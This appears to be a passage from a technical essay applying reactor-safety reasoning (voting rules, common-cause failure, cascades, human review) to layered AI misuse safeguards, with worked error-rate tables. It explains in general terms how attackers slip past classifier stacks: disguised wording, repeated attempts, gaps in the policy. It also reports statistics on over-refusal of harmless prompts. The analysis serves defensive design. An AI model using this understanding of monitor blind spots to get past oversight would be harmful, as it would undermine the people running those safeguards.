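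Suppose that 1% of harmful requests fall outside a policy's wording and every layer misses all of them. Suppose also that each layer misses 2% of the remaining requests, independently of the others. Three layers then miss

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02³ = 0.010008

or about 1% of all harmful requests.

| Layers | Miss rate on requests the policy covers | Miss rate on all harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2.98% |
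| Two | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| Three | 0.0008% | 1.0008% |
| Three, each twice as accurate | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |
| Two, plus one built from another text that misses 20% of everything | 0.008% | 0.21% |

The third layer removes almost no misses, and doubling the accuracy of all three layers also removes almost none. Replacing the third layer with one that is ten times less accurate cuts misses almost fivefold, provided that the new layer's policy does not share the original policy's omissions. Any two of the original layers have a ρ of 0 on the requests that the policy covers but 0.33 on all harmful requests.

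Assuming that every layer misses every request the policy omits is pessimistic, because a classifier may recognise a harm that resembles its training examples. The protected model's refusal training also covers a broader range of harms than a single list about chemistry. However, that training alone stopped only 14% of attacks in Anthropic's automated test, compared with more than 95% when the classifiers were added.

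Developers also have good reasons to suppress ideas of harm that differ from the policy. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers worked better when they started from a model without refusal training. They suggest that refusal training had left biases that conflicted with the constitution, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful. Removing those biases reduces false alarms, but it also removes a judgment of what is dangerous that differs from the policy's.

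A second kind of error occurs when every layer misunderstands a term in the same way. Anthropic's list allows "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", and somebody has to decide where basic information ends. In the three-country reactor project, each team read the requirements for itself, so most of the faults caused by unclear wording appeared in only one program. In Anthropic's method, all the classifiers learn from examples shaped by one model's reading of that phrase. Human programmers can also ask what a phrase means, and Bishop reports that the teams in one NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each. A model generating examples will normally just choose an interpretation.

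The third problem is that tests built from the policy cannot reveal what it leaves out. Anthropic's automated test disguised ten chemical-weapons questions in thousands of ways, and 5,681 of the attempts used disguises the classifiers had not been trained on. This is a demanding test of whether an attacker can hide a known harm, but because the questions stayed the same, it gives little information about harms that nobody had listed. Attacks on the first system had the same limit. The attackers could use any method, but Anthropic paid them for answers to ten questions it had chosen. The choice of questions mattered, because more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

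Other developers tie the tests to the text even more closely. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) treats its constitution as "the source of truth" and uses it to generate, balance, audit and evaluate the training data. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which the classifier's instructions, the guidelines for human labellers, the customer documentation and the test suites all come from one document per category. This makes the labels consistent, as intended, but a harm missing from the document will also be missing from the tests, so the omission won't lower the classifier's score.

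In the example above, a test drawn from the policy would show a miss rate of one in 125,000 harmful requests, when the true rate is one in 100.

Reactor engineers have made this mistake too. Years after the three-country project, researchers compared its supposedly perfect programs with newly corrected versions. According to Bishop, they found that the supposedly perfect ones shared a fault, which had survived because the acceptance test was wrong.

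### Faults that begin in the requirements

Evidence on how many serious faults come from requirements is limited, but some experiments show that these faults are unusually hard to remove. Bishop describes a German reactor-protection experiment in which three teams wrote programs from one specification. The researchers counted 104 faults, 12 of them from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed only 17% of the specification faults but 91% of the others, so specification faults rose from 12% of the total to 56%. In the three-country project, their share was 100%.

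The figures come from small experiments in the 1980s, and better procedures can lower them. In UCLA's flight-control experiment, a coordinator sent every specification correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. Only two of 93 faults were both shared and related to the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to act on a change.

Such procedures fix unclear requirements, but a clear requirement can still be wrong. Bishop warns that relying too much on diverse software may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". Industry has several ways to protect against this.

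Two of the experiments in Bishop's review gave teams different specifications of the same task, written in different notations. More formal notations reduced gaps and ambiguities, but Bishop is doubtful about routinely using several specifications. They may not mean the same thing, and he thinks most projects would use one good method unless they could prove the versions equivalent. Provably equivalent specifications, though, will share any mistake about what the system should do.

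Under functional diversity, two systems protect against the same danger by doing different jobs. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) argues that using different teams, languages or vendors is not evidence that programs will fail independently if they must meet the same requirements. Functional diversity assumes only that the requirements are "independent and different", not that the code is independent. Canada requires two diverse shutdown systems in its power reactors. In its CANDU reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, and either can stop the reactor on its own.

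In a hazard analysis, the analyst starts from the accidents that could happen and works out how the system might cause or fail to prevent them. This can reveal dangers that the requirements never mention. MIL-STD-882C, the American defence standard that the committee describes, requires contractors to identify hazards early and then remove or control each one. At the Darlington plant in Canada, engineers did a hazard analysis of the shutdown software and used the results to make the code more tolerant of faults and to add 40 checks that the software runs on itself. In a separate experiment, however, programmers who wrote such checks introduced more errors than the checks found.

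**Comparison of versions.** Engineers give separately written programs the same inputs and investigate every difference in the outputs. When researchers reran the three-country project this way, they found 31 of the 33 faults. In two other experiments, the method found only about half to two-thirds of the known faults. Bishop suggests that this was partly because those researchers treated the majority answer as correct, so two faulty programs could outvote a correct one. Engineers looking for specification errors need to see these disagreements, which a vote hides.

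### Comparing readings of an AI policy

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison method to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving a balanced answer, and sent them to twelve models from four companies. Three of the twelve then judged whether the answers of the five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. One judge, o3, was among those five, so it also judged its own answers.

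The judges flagged the answers of all five models on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where OpenAI's models gave very different answers. If five different answers to one question all seem to break the rules, the rules themselves may conflict. Zhang and colleagues found contradictory and ambiguous passages when they examined such cases.

The judges also disagreed with one another, although each had the complete text. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles. A developer could have several models write training examples from the same policy and then investigate the categories where their interpretations differ.

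Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that comparing models cannot reveal a contradiction that every model resolves in the same way. Models may also disagree because they were trained differently. The researchers therefore had a language model examine the Model Spec directly. They divided it into 405 rules, grouped related rules, and asked the model for a concrete situation in which two rules could not both be followed. The model proposed 13 conflicts, and people confirmed five of them.

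In one case, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. One rule tells the model to leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change, and another says that code should run. This conflict is harmless, but the same method could compare the allowed and forbidden parts of a safety policy. It can't find a harm that neither part mentions, because it compares only the text.

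Zhang and colleagues built their test requests from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations. Because the requests did not come from the Model Spec, they could cover situations that OpenAI's writers had not considered.

### A second text

The AI counterpart of an independent hazard analysis is a threat model written by outside experts. It describes who might cause a particular harm, the steps they would take and the help they would need at each one. Anthropic's paper credits three of its own authors with advising on the areas of harm. These advisers may be excellent, but the same company then wrote the list, trained the classifiers and chose the test questions. Outside experts should write their threat model before they see the developer's policy, because people who have read a list tend to think in its categories.

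The developer can then check how much of the outside list its policy covers. If experts list 50 dangerous kinds of help and the policy mentions 45 of them, a first estimate is that the policy covers 90% of all dangerous kinds. The true figure is probably lower, because the experts and the policy writers will both remember the well-known dangers and may forget the same obscure ones.

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's safeguards is a partial example because SecureBio decided for itself which biology requests a system should refuse. Sorting the requests that got through by whether OpenAI's policy covers them would show how many misses come from the policy itself.

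Another approach is to state the second set of rules in terms of actions, such as "never send customer files outside the company". Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained guard models that read the record of an agent's behaviour and identify which of the operator's rules, supplied at run time, it has broken. Their middle-sized model was correct in 89% of cases on one benchmark and 72% on another. For a rule as definite as the one about customer files, a permission check would be more reliable than a learned guard, but some rules about actions still need judgement.

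Someone other than the model's developer can also write the action rules. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) notes that developers train both models and their guard models to follow principles the developers have defined, which the organisations using them don't control. A bank or hospital that writes its own rules for an agent adds a second policy that it does control. It will know about dangers in its own work that the developer overlooked, but it may know little about dangers outside its field. Few banks, for example, have much expertise in viruses.

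### When the texts disagree

Two separately written policies will give different answers to some requests. Reactor designers can usually accept such differences. Near the limit at which a reactor should trip, either decision is safe, and Bishop notes that a small discrepancy only delays the trip until conditions change. Differences are a bigger problem in railway signalling. Two programs may each safely resolve a conflict between trains, one by stopping the first train and the other by stopping the second, so the designers have to make them agree on one plan.

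Disagreements over a usage policy are often about more than how to read a borderline case. An outside virologist may think help with a certain experiment is too dangerous, while the developer thinks refusing it would block useful medicine. More data may narrow the gap, but it can't settle the part that comes from disagreeing about how much risk to accept. Even with a single text, Zhang and colleagues' judges disagreed on about three answers in ten. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower, but two different texts would produce more disagreement than one.

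*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that law has established ways to deal with ambiguous rules, while current methods of training AI systems have no equivalent. The paper proposes instructions modelled on the principles judges use to interpret statutes, and a process for rewriting rules until different readers apply them consistently. Both would help when several models read one policy, but a developer would still have to decide whose policy should prevail.

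OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, so a higher rule overrides a lower one. Xie and colleagues searched only for conflicts between rules of the same rank, which the ranking can't resolve. They reported the five they found to the document's developers, who began internal discussions. Reporting conflicts this way works because OpenAI controls the whole text, whereas nobody controls both a developer's policy and an outside expert's.

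In practice the developer settles disputes between its own policy and the outside text, since it runs the system. If it does this by rewriting the outside text to match its policy each time, the outside text gradually becomes a copy and stops protecting against the policy's errors. It would be better to leave the outside text as it is, let the developer overrule it for a named category of request, and record the reason. If a harmful request in that category later gets through, the developer can then tell whether its policy missed the danger or whether it knew about the danger and accepted it.

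## Voting among safeguards: missed trips against spurious trips

Diverse layers will sometimes disagree about a request, so the stack needs a rule for how many of them must flag it before the system acts. Engineers write such rules as K-out-of-N. The process-safety consultancy Kenexis explains in *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) that the first number is how many devices must call for a trip and the second is how many there are, so 2oo3 means two out of three. Designers choose a rule by weighing the level of safety they need against the frequency and cost of spurious trips.

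### Two out of four

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, describes one reactor trip from the sensor to the control rods. Four channels measure the pressure in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant in a pressurized water reactor from boiling. Each channel has its own power supply and an electronic switch that compares the reading with a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch. When the reading reaches the limit, the switch turns off its output, which opens one contact in a logic circuit. The reactor keeps running with one contact open. If a second channel also opens its contact, the circuit cuts power to a coil that holds a breaker closed. The breaker opens, the rod drives lose power, and the rods fall into the core.

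Two separate copies of the logic, called trains, receive all four signals, and each controls its own breaker. Either breaker can cut power to all the rod drives. The reactor therefore uses 2oo4 voting among its sensors and 1oo2 among its trains. Each step in the trip works by switching something off, so a loss of input power, the most likely failure according to the manual, leaves the system in a safe or acceptable state.

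With 2oo4 voting, one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. 2oo3 voting also has this property, but only while all three channels are in service. If technicians bypass one channel of a 2oo4 system, the other three continue as a 2oo3 system. In *Issue 120*, a safety question raised in 1985, the NRC considered fitting older plants with bypass switches. A plant with only three channels would drop to 2oo2 during a bypass, and one failed channel could then block the trip.

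Technicians can also put the channel under test into its tripped state, which casts one vote in advance, so any of the other three channels can shut down the plant. The B&W Owners Group, which represents utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, argued that bypassing the channel is safer because the remaining 2oo3 voting still trips on a real danger and resists false alarms. According to the NRC, human error, a brief disturbance or a fault could trip a second channel during a test. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that protection systems were the second-largest source of reactor trips in the period it studied, and that the overwhelming majority of these trips happened during maintenance or testing.

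### The error rates of each rule

Suppose each channel misses a danger with probability p and wrongly calls for action with probability s, and the channels fail independently. A KooN system misses the danger when at least N − K + 1 channels miss it. It trips spuriously when at least K channels wrongly call for action.

A 1oo2 system misses only if both channels miss, which has probability p². Either channel can cause a spurious trip, so that probability is 1 − (1 − s)², or about 2s. In 2oo2 the formulas swap, so the probability of a miss is 1 − (1 − p)², or about 2p, and the probability of a spurious trip is s². A 2oo3 system misses if at least two channels miss. Exactly two miss with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three miss with probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. The table uses channels that each miss 5% of harmful requests (p = 0.05) and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones (s =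 0.001).

| Rule | Missed trips | At p = 5% | Spurious trips | At s = 0.1%, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | p | 5% | s | 1,000 |
| 1oo2 | p² | 0.25% | 1 − (1 − s)² | 1,999 |
| 2oo2 | 2p − p² | 9.75% | s² | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.725% | 3s² − 2s³ | 3 |
| 1oo3 | p³ | 0.0125% | 1 − (1 − s)³ | 2,997 |
| 2oo4 | 4p³ − 3p⁴ | 0.048% | 6s² − 8s³ + 3s⁴ | 6 |

1oo3 misses 1/58 as many dangers as 2oo3 but trips spuriously 1,000 times as often. 2oo4 has about a fifth as many missed trips as 1oo2 and less than 1/300 as many spurious trips. Putting one channel of a 2oo4 system into its tripped state turns the system into 1oo3, which at these rates multiplies spurious trips by 500.

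Majority voting among three channels (2oo3) reduces misses only if each channel catches more than half of dangers. Three independent channels that each miss 60% of dangers would together miss 65% under 2oo3.

### The beta factor

Actual reactor failures do not follow these formulas because most of them are shared. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* analysed operating records from 1984 to 1995 and estimated that the automatic system fails about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands. Common-cause failures account for about 95% of that. The largest contributor, at 46%, is the failure of one type of circuit card that each train needs to cut power to its breaker. If both cards fail, the automatic system cannot act on the sensors' votes. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant that was shut down, and a fifth pressure sensor would not have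 helped. Operators can bypass the cards with the manual trip, and counting it lowers the estimated failure rate by about three-quarters.

The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that hit all the channels at once. A channel that misses a proportion p of dangers then misses βp together with the others and (1 − β)p on its own. For 1oo3 that gives

P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 5% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.5% and the second about 0.009%. The system misses 0.51% of dangers, about 40 times as many as it would if its channels were independent.

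False alarms can have a common cause too, as the NRC warns, so the next table applies a β of 10% to both kinds of error.

| Rule | Missed trips | Spurious trips per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 0.70% | 1,899 |
| 2oo2 | 9.25% | 101 |
| 2oo3 | 1.09% | 102 |
| 1oo3 | 0.51% | 2,797 |
| 2oo4 | 0.54% | 105 |

Shared failures weaken the case for letting any single layer block a request. If the channels fail independently, 1oo3 misses about a quarter as many dangers as 2oo4. If 10% of each channel's failures are shared (β = 10%), the two miss almost the same number, but 1oo3 still trips spuriously 27 times as often.

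For two layers with equal and fairly low miss rates, β is close to the correlation ρ. A β of 10% is therefore optimistic for similar layers. The prompt and response checks in OpenAI's biology monitor had an estimated ρ of 0.39. At a β of 0.4, layers that each miss 5% would together miss at least 2%, however many there were. The beta-factor model can also be too pessimistic, because it counts every shared failure as a failure of every channel. Two guard models may share a weakness that an account monitor doesn't have.

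Common-cause failures also have different causes in reactor protection systems and learned safeguards. Idaho National Laboratory attributes 80% of common-cause events in reactor protection systems to normal wear or to conditions outside specification, and reports that most of these events degraded the equipment without disabling it. Technicians can often find a drifting instrument in a routine test before it fails. A learned layer's blind spot is present from the first day, and routine tests will find it only if they include the kind of request the layer misses.

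### A veto on mostly harmless traffic

Many safeguard stacks use a veto, or 1oo-N vote, in which a flag from any one layer blocks the request. This is a problem because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and uses layers with the error rates above and a β of 10%.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
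|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 50 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 2oo3 | 11 | 1,020 | 49% |
| 2oo4 | 5 | 1,050 | 49% |
| 1oo3 | 5 | 28,000 | 3% |

Changing from 2oo3 to 1oo3 stops about six more harmful requests and refuses about 27,000 more harmless ones. A developer may accept that if the six could produce working instructions for a pathogen, but probably not if they are requests for insults. The voting rule should therefore depend on the kind of harm instead of being the same for the whole usage policy.

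Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their seven layers for false refusals caused by vetoes, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones in their test. The unprotected Vicuna model refused 8% of the harmless prompts, and with a single layer added the refusal rate ranged from 8% to 39%.

| Seven layers with a veto | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Predicted by counting every prompt that any single layer refused | 60% |
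| Predicted if the layers' refusals were independent | 81% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 83% |

The first prediction is lower than the second because the layers refused many of the same prompts. When any layer can veto a request, correlated misses let more attacks through, but correlated false alarms reduce the number of harmless requests refused. Designers want a layer that differs from the rest because it can catch attacks the others miss, but such a layer also tends to refuse harmless requests that the others would allow.

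The assembled stack lost the benefit of this overlap. Two of its layers, the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator, change what the model generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

The guard model alone refused 26% of the harmless counterparts. Adding the other six layers raised that to 83% but hardly improved protection against the first automated attack. Without the guard, the six layers refused 82% of the harmless prompts and let through 57% of the attacks, so an attacker got an answer about three times as often as someone asking a harmless question.

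These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones and the protected model is old. But false-alarm rates depend on the traffic. The middle-layer probe, set to flag 1% of general instructions, blocked 26% of these harmless prompts. A developer who measures s on everyday conversations will underestimate it for chemistry teachers and security researchers.

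### Cascades

Under a veto, every layer must check a harmless request before it gets an answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the layers that use less computing first, but this saves computing only when an early layer blocks a request, which is rare in normal use. In a cascade, such as OpenAI's two-tier misuse monitor, a detector that uses little computing checks everything, and one that uses more checks only what the first flags.

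A cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so it is a 2oo2 system. If the cheap stage misses a proportion p₁ of harmful requests and the costly stage misses a proportion p₂ of those it receives, then

P(miss) = p₁ + (1 − p₁)·p₂

If the cheap stage costs c₁ per request, the costly stage costs c₂, and the cheap stage passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost per request is c₁ + f·c₂. The example below assumes that the costly stage costs 50 times as much as the cheap one and misses 2%.

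| Arrangement | Cheap stage misses | Traffic passed on | Total misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly detector reads everything | – | 100% | 2% | 1 |
| Cascade, strict threshold | 5% | 1% | 6.9% | 0.03 |
| Cascade, loose threshold | 0.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.12 |

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, so the developer should set the first threshold loosely. Even then, the cascade costs about an eighth as much as running the more expensive second detector on everything.

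Correlation between the stages' misses lowers the strict cascade's miss rate. If both stages miss the same requests, the cascade misses only 5%, because the second stage adds no misses of its own. Making the two stages different reduces false alarms but not misses. To reduce misses, a developer needs diversity within the first stage, as in OpenAI's set of topical classifiers. Two independent first-stage detectors that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, leaving the second stage as the main source of misses.

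Anthropic has published production figures for two generations of its classifiers. The newer system, which Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026, is a cascade. It refused 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing that their baseline classifier needed to read every exchange in full. The older system, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, had no cascade and checked all prompts and answers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%.

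A 0.05% refusal rate on ten million requests is 5,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of the requests were harmful, at least four refusals in five would be mistakes. The rate is also an average over all traffic. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused nearly 5% of the biology requests they should have answered, a more relevant figure for a biologist.

### Voting among learned models

Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) adapted N-version programming to learned models, such as those that recognise objects for a self-driving car. It distinguished model diversity, which comes from using different models, from input diversity, which comes from giving the models different views of the same thing, such as images from two cameras at different angles.

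He measured model diversity by the overlap α, the number of inputs on which both models fail divided by the number on which the better model fails. For input diversity he used the probability that a model that failed on one view will also fail on the second. That quantity, written r here, is unrelated to the beta factor. If the models fail with probabilities f₁ and f₂, and the first is at least as good as the second, the system fails with these probabilities:

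- two models with one view: α·f₁
- one model with two views: r·f₁
- two models with two views: f₁·[r·α + (1 − r)·(f₂ − α·f₁)/(1 − f₁)]

Suppose each model fails 20% of the time, α is 0.5 and r is 0.4. Two models looking at one view both fail 10% of the time, one model with two views fails 8% of the time, and two models with a view each fail 5.5% of the time. (A shortened formula at the end of Machida's derivation gives 6%, but it does not follow from the earlier steps.)

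Machida counts a two-model system as failed only if both models are wrong. For a safeguard, this corresponds to a veto, where either model alone can cause a trip, and it measures only missed trips. It leaves out spurious trips, which a second view can add as easily as a second model can. Two views are also less useful when an attacker controls both. Two cameras see the same road from different places, but someone who writes a disguised prompt can also ask for a disguised answer.

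Afrin and Machida, in *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, later compared majority voting with a recovery block, which needs less computation. Two light image classifiers run first, and the system accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, a heavier transformer model decides, either alone or by voting with them. The recovery block responded faster than running all three models every time. The best three-model combination was right on 93.7% of images in a set with 100 categories, compared with 91.8% for the best single model. On an easier set with ten categories, it scored 98.67%, below the best single model's 98.69%.

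A recovery block calls the compute-intensive model only when the lightweight ones disagree, so it cannot correct a mistake they share. Two lightweight guards built on the same base model would often agree that a disguised request is harmless, and the request would never reach the compute-intensive guard.

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies 2oo3 voting to safety classification. Three small language models from different developers each classify a response as harmful or not, and the system flags it if at least two classify it as harmful. Chen and colleagues tested all 20 possible trios from a pool of six judges on five models' responses to 5,000 prompts. They compared the trios with three copies of one Llama model and with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify safety. A much larger Qwen model supplied the reference labels. The table gives the median for the mixed trios.

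| Model being judged | Misses, mixed trio | Misses, three copies | False alarms, mixed trio | False alarms, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 50% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 59% | 49% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 78% | 69% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% | 62% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 63% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

On three of the five models, the median mixed trio raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful responses than the three copies. On the other two, it did the opposite. Chen and colleagues rightly call the results a range of operating points, and they recommend the method for sorting responses by risk rather than as a complete safeguard. Majority voting is also a poor fit for judges this weak, because it makes misses more common once each judge misses more than half of the harmful responses.

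The number of votes to flag a response was more informative than the majority decision. The share of responses that were actually harmful rose with each additional vote, and the most important increase came between one vote and two. A stack could act on the number of votes, for example by recording a single flag for later checks and refusing after two.

### A refusal is not a shutdown

The formulas give the probability of a miss on one demand, but a refused user can try again. If a stack misses a proportion m of attempts and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. For the 1oo3 system above with a β of 10%, m is 0.51%, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 40%. It is 66% for 2oo3 and over 99% for a single layer. The chance is higher for an attacker who learns from each refusal, and lower for one who repeats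 a request that every layer detects.

Reactor protection usually benefits from time, because if one channel misses a rise in pressure and the pressure keeps rising, the other channels and the limits on other quantities have further chances to detect the problem. With a chatbot, more time lets an attacker keep trying, unless the system counts failed attempts and slows or suspends the account.

Spurious trips also do less harm in AI safeguards than in a reactor, because users can retry. A student whose chemistry question is refused can often rephrase it and get an answer within a minute. But a system that counts refusals against an account may wrongly flag this student as an attacker, so refusals are not strong evidence of bad intent when false alarms are frequent.

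A reactor also has an action that is safe in almost any emergency, which is to drop the rods and stop the chain reaction. Operators still have to cool the fuel afterwards. Other protective actions in a reactor are less clearly safe. According to the NRC document on testing, technicians did not put the channels for containment spray, which drenches the reactor building, into the tripped state during tests. This was probably because an unnecessary spray would do damage.

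Withholding the answer to a question about a dangerous virus is usually close to a safe state, but stopping an agent partway through a job often isn't. An agent moving customer records might have deleted the old database before it finished checking the new one, and stopping it then could leave the company without a usable database. Letting it continue would be worse if someone had hijacked it. No voting rule can settle whether to stop the agent, because both errors may be serious and which one is worse changes from step to step.

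Developers can create something closer to a safe state by designing tasks that can be safely interrupted. If the agent has to copy the records, verify the copy and only then delete the original, a monitor can stop it between any two steps without losing data, so a single flag from any layer can be enough to pause it. Developers can also imitate reactor trips, which work by cutting power. An agent's access to a payment system could expire every few minutes unless the monitor renews it. If the monitor crashed, the agent would lose access, much as a reactor's control rods fall when the power fails.

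## Human reviewers as a separate channel

If a reactor's automatic protection fails, its operators can still drop the control rods and start cooling by hand. In plants with digital protection systems, the NRC requires displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of those systems and unlikely to fail from the same cause. Operators must be able to use them to control the nuclear reaction, cool the core, maintain the supply of coolant, and seal the containment and keep it intact. An applicant can propose a different arrangement if it makes the plant equally safe.

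The manual controls don't have to be hardwired, but they should connect downstream of any equipment that the common-cause failure could disable, so that their signals don't have to pass through a failed computer.

An operator is a separate channel only if an instrument that still works shows the danger. The NRC considers a plant that replaces its analogue alarm panels with digital ones. A defect in the new panels might leave every automatic function working but keep the operators from noticing that they need to act. The simplest analysis then assumes that they don't act. An applicant who assumes otherwise has to justify it, for instance by showing that other indicators would reveal the problem.

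### What a reviewer of flags can recover

Human reviewers often learn about misuse of an AI system from a classifier. Suppose again that a service receives ten million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and that its classifier misses 5% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The classifier then sends about 10,950 requests to the reviewers. The table assumes the reviewers recognise every harmless request.

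| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 50 | 10,000 |
| Classifier, then a perfect reviewer | 50 | 0 |
| Classifier, then a reviewer who wrongly clears 10% of harmful requests | 145 | 0 |
| Perfect reviewer who reads everything | 0 | 0 |

Human review of flagged requests is a cascade with a person as its second stage. A perfect reviewer removes every false alarm but can't catch any of the 50 misses, because those requests never reach the review queue. An imperfect reviewer adds more misses.

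Reviewing whole accounts catches some requests that the classifier misses. If a user sends three harmful requests and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it misses all three once in 8,000 cases. A reviewer who opens the account after a single flag can read the other two requests. But an attacker who has found a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise will use it every time, and the account will never produce a flag.

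Human review is a second channel only if some of its cases come from somewhere other than the classifier. A developer can have people read a random sample of unflagged traffic. This can in principle reveal any kind of miss, but harmful requests are so rare that most samples contain none. The 50 misses in the example are about one in 200,000 unflagged requests, so reviewers would have to read about 600,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling within a subject is more practical. If 50,000 of the unflagged requests concern biology, and all 50 misses are among them, reading 3,000 gives the same chance.

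A sample of conversations for human review is only as independent as the method that selects it. In OpenAI's stack, reviewers could read biology conversations that the topical classifier forwarded to the safety reasoner and the reasoner cleared. They would find harmful conversations that the reasoner missed, but not those that the classifier failed to forward.

Reports from users and outsiders don't depend on any classifier. They work best when the harm has a victim who notices it, as with fraud or harassment. They are less useful when someone asks for help with a pathogen and gets it, because that person won't report it.

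Threat intelligence is information about attackers that comes from outside the conversation under review, such as a jailbreak circulating on a forum or a group of accounts that share a payment card. It can lead reviewers to people whose messages never triggered a flag, though often only after an attack has worked.

Developers have published more about outside reports and threat intelligence than about random sampling. Anthropic paid outsiders to report ways to get past its classifiers, and it traced the distillation campaigns through account data. OpenAI describes human review that starts from flagged conversations and from accounts that cross a risk threshold. Such a threshold can bring in cases that the text classifiers missed only if it also uses account signals other than their flags.

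### People and automated graders on the same answers

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared human and automated judgements in their study of seven safeguards. One of the two researchers labelled 618 of the protected model's answers as harmful or not, without seeing the automated verdicts or knowing which safeguard had been in place.

Most of the chosen answers were hard cases. On 341, five runs of the automated grader had disagreed. On another 197, the grader had refused to judge, and a second grader from a different developer had decided. The remaining 80 were randomly selected from answers on which all five runs had agreed.

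| | Person: harmful | Person: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders: harmful | 342 | 60 | 402 |
| Graders: not harmful | 152 | 64 | 216 |
| Total | 494 | 124 | 618 |

If the person's labels are correct, 85% of the answers that the graders called harmful were harmful (precision), and the graders found 69% of all the harmful answers (recall). An independent human reader would have added a good deal of protection on these cases, since the graders passed 152 answers that the person considered harmful.

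The person's labels are also uncertain. The person agreed with the grader's majority verdict on 56% of the answers that had split the grader, which is no better than chance, and on only 79% of the unanimous answers. The person was fairly consistent, giving the same label to 93% of 124 answers on a second reading, but another person might have applied a different standard. The sample overrepresents difficult answers, so the graders' recall on ordinary ones is probably higher than 69%.

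Alotaibi and Ahmed checked whether the choice of labels affected their main result. Using the person's labels where available raised the attack's success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. The correlation between attacks on the bare model fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and they still found no evidence that any two layers shared a weakness beyond that baseline.

The grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and the second grader found 167 of those harmful. Counting these refusals as "not harmful" would have understated the attack's success by 7 to 9 points per safeguard. A monitor that gives no verdict should therefore send the case to a person instead of letting it through by default.

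### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

The researcher who labelled those answers worked without seeing the graders' verdicts. A reviewer in a misuse team may see the classifier's score, its category or a written explanation before reading the conversation. People tend to rely too much on such output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them, and in a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found both.

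*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
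|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose an AI system is wrong on 5% of cases and very experienced readers respond to it as they did here. The system and the reader are then both wrong on 2.7% of cases, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent, so the formula for two layers gives a ρ of about 0.2. With inexperienced readers, both are wrong on 4% of cases and ρ is about 0.3. The experimenters decided which suggestions were wrong, so most of this correlation probably comes from readers seeing the suggestion rather than from the scans being hard.

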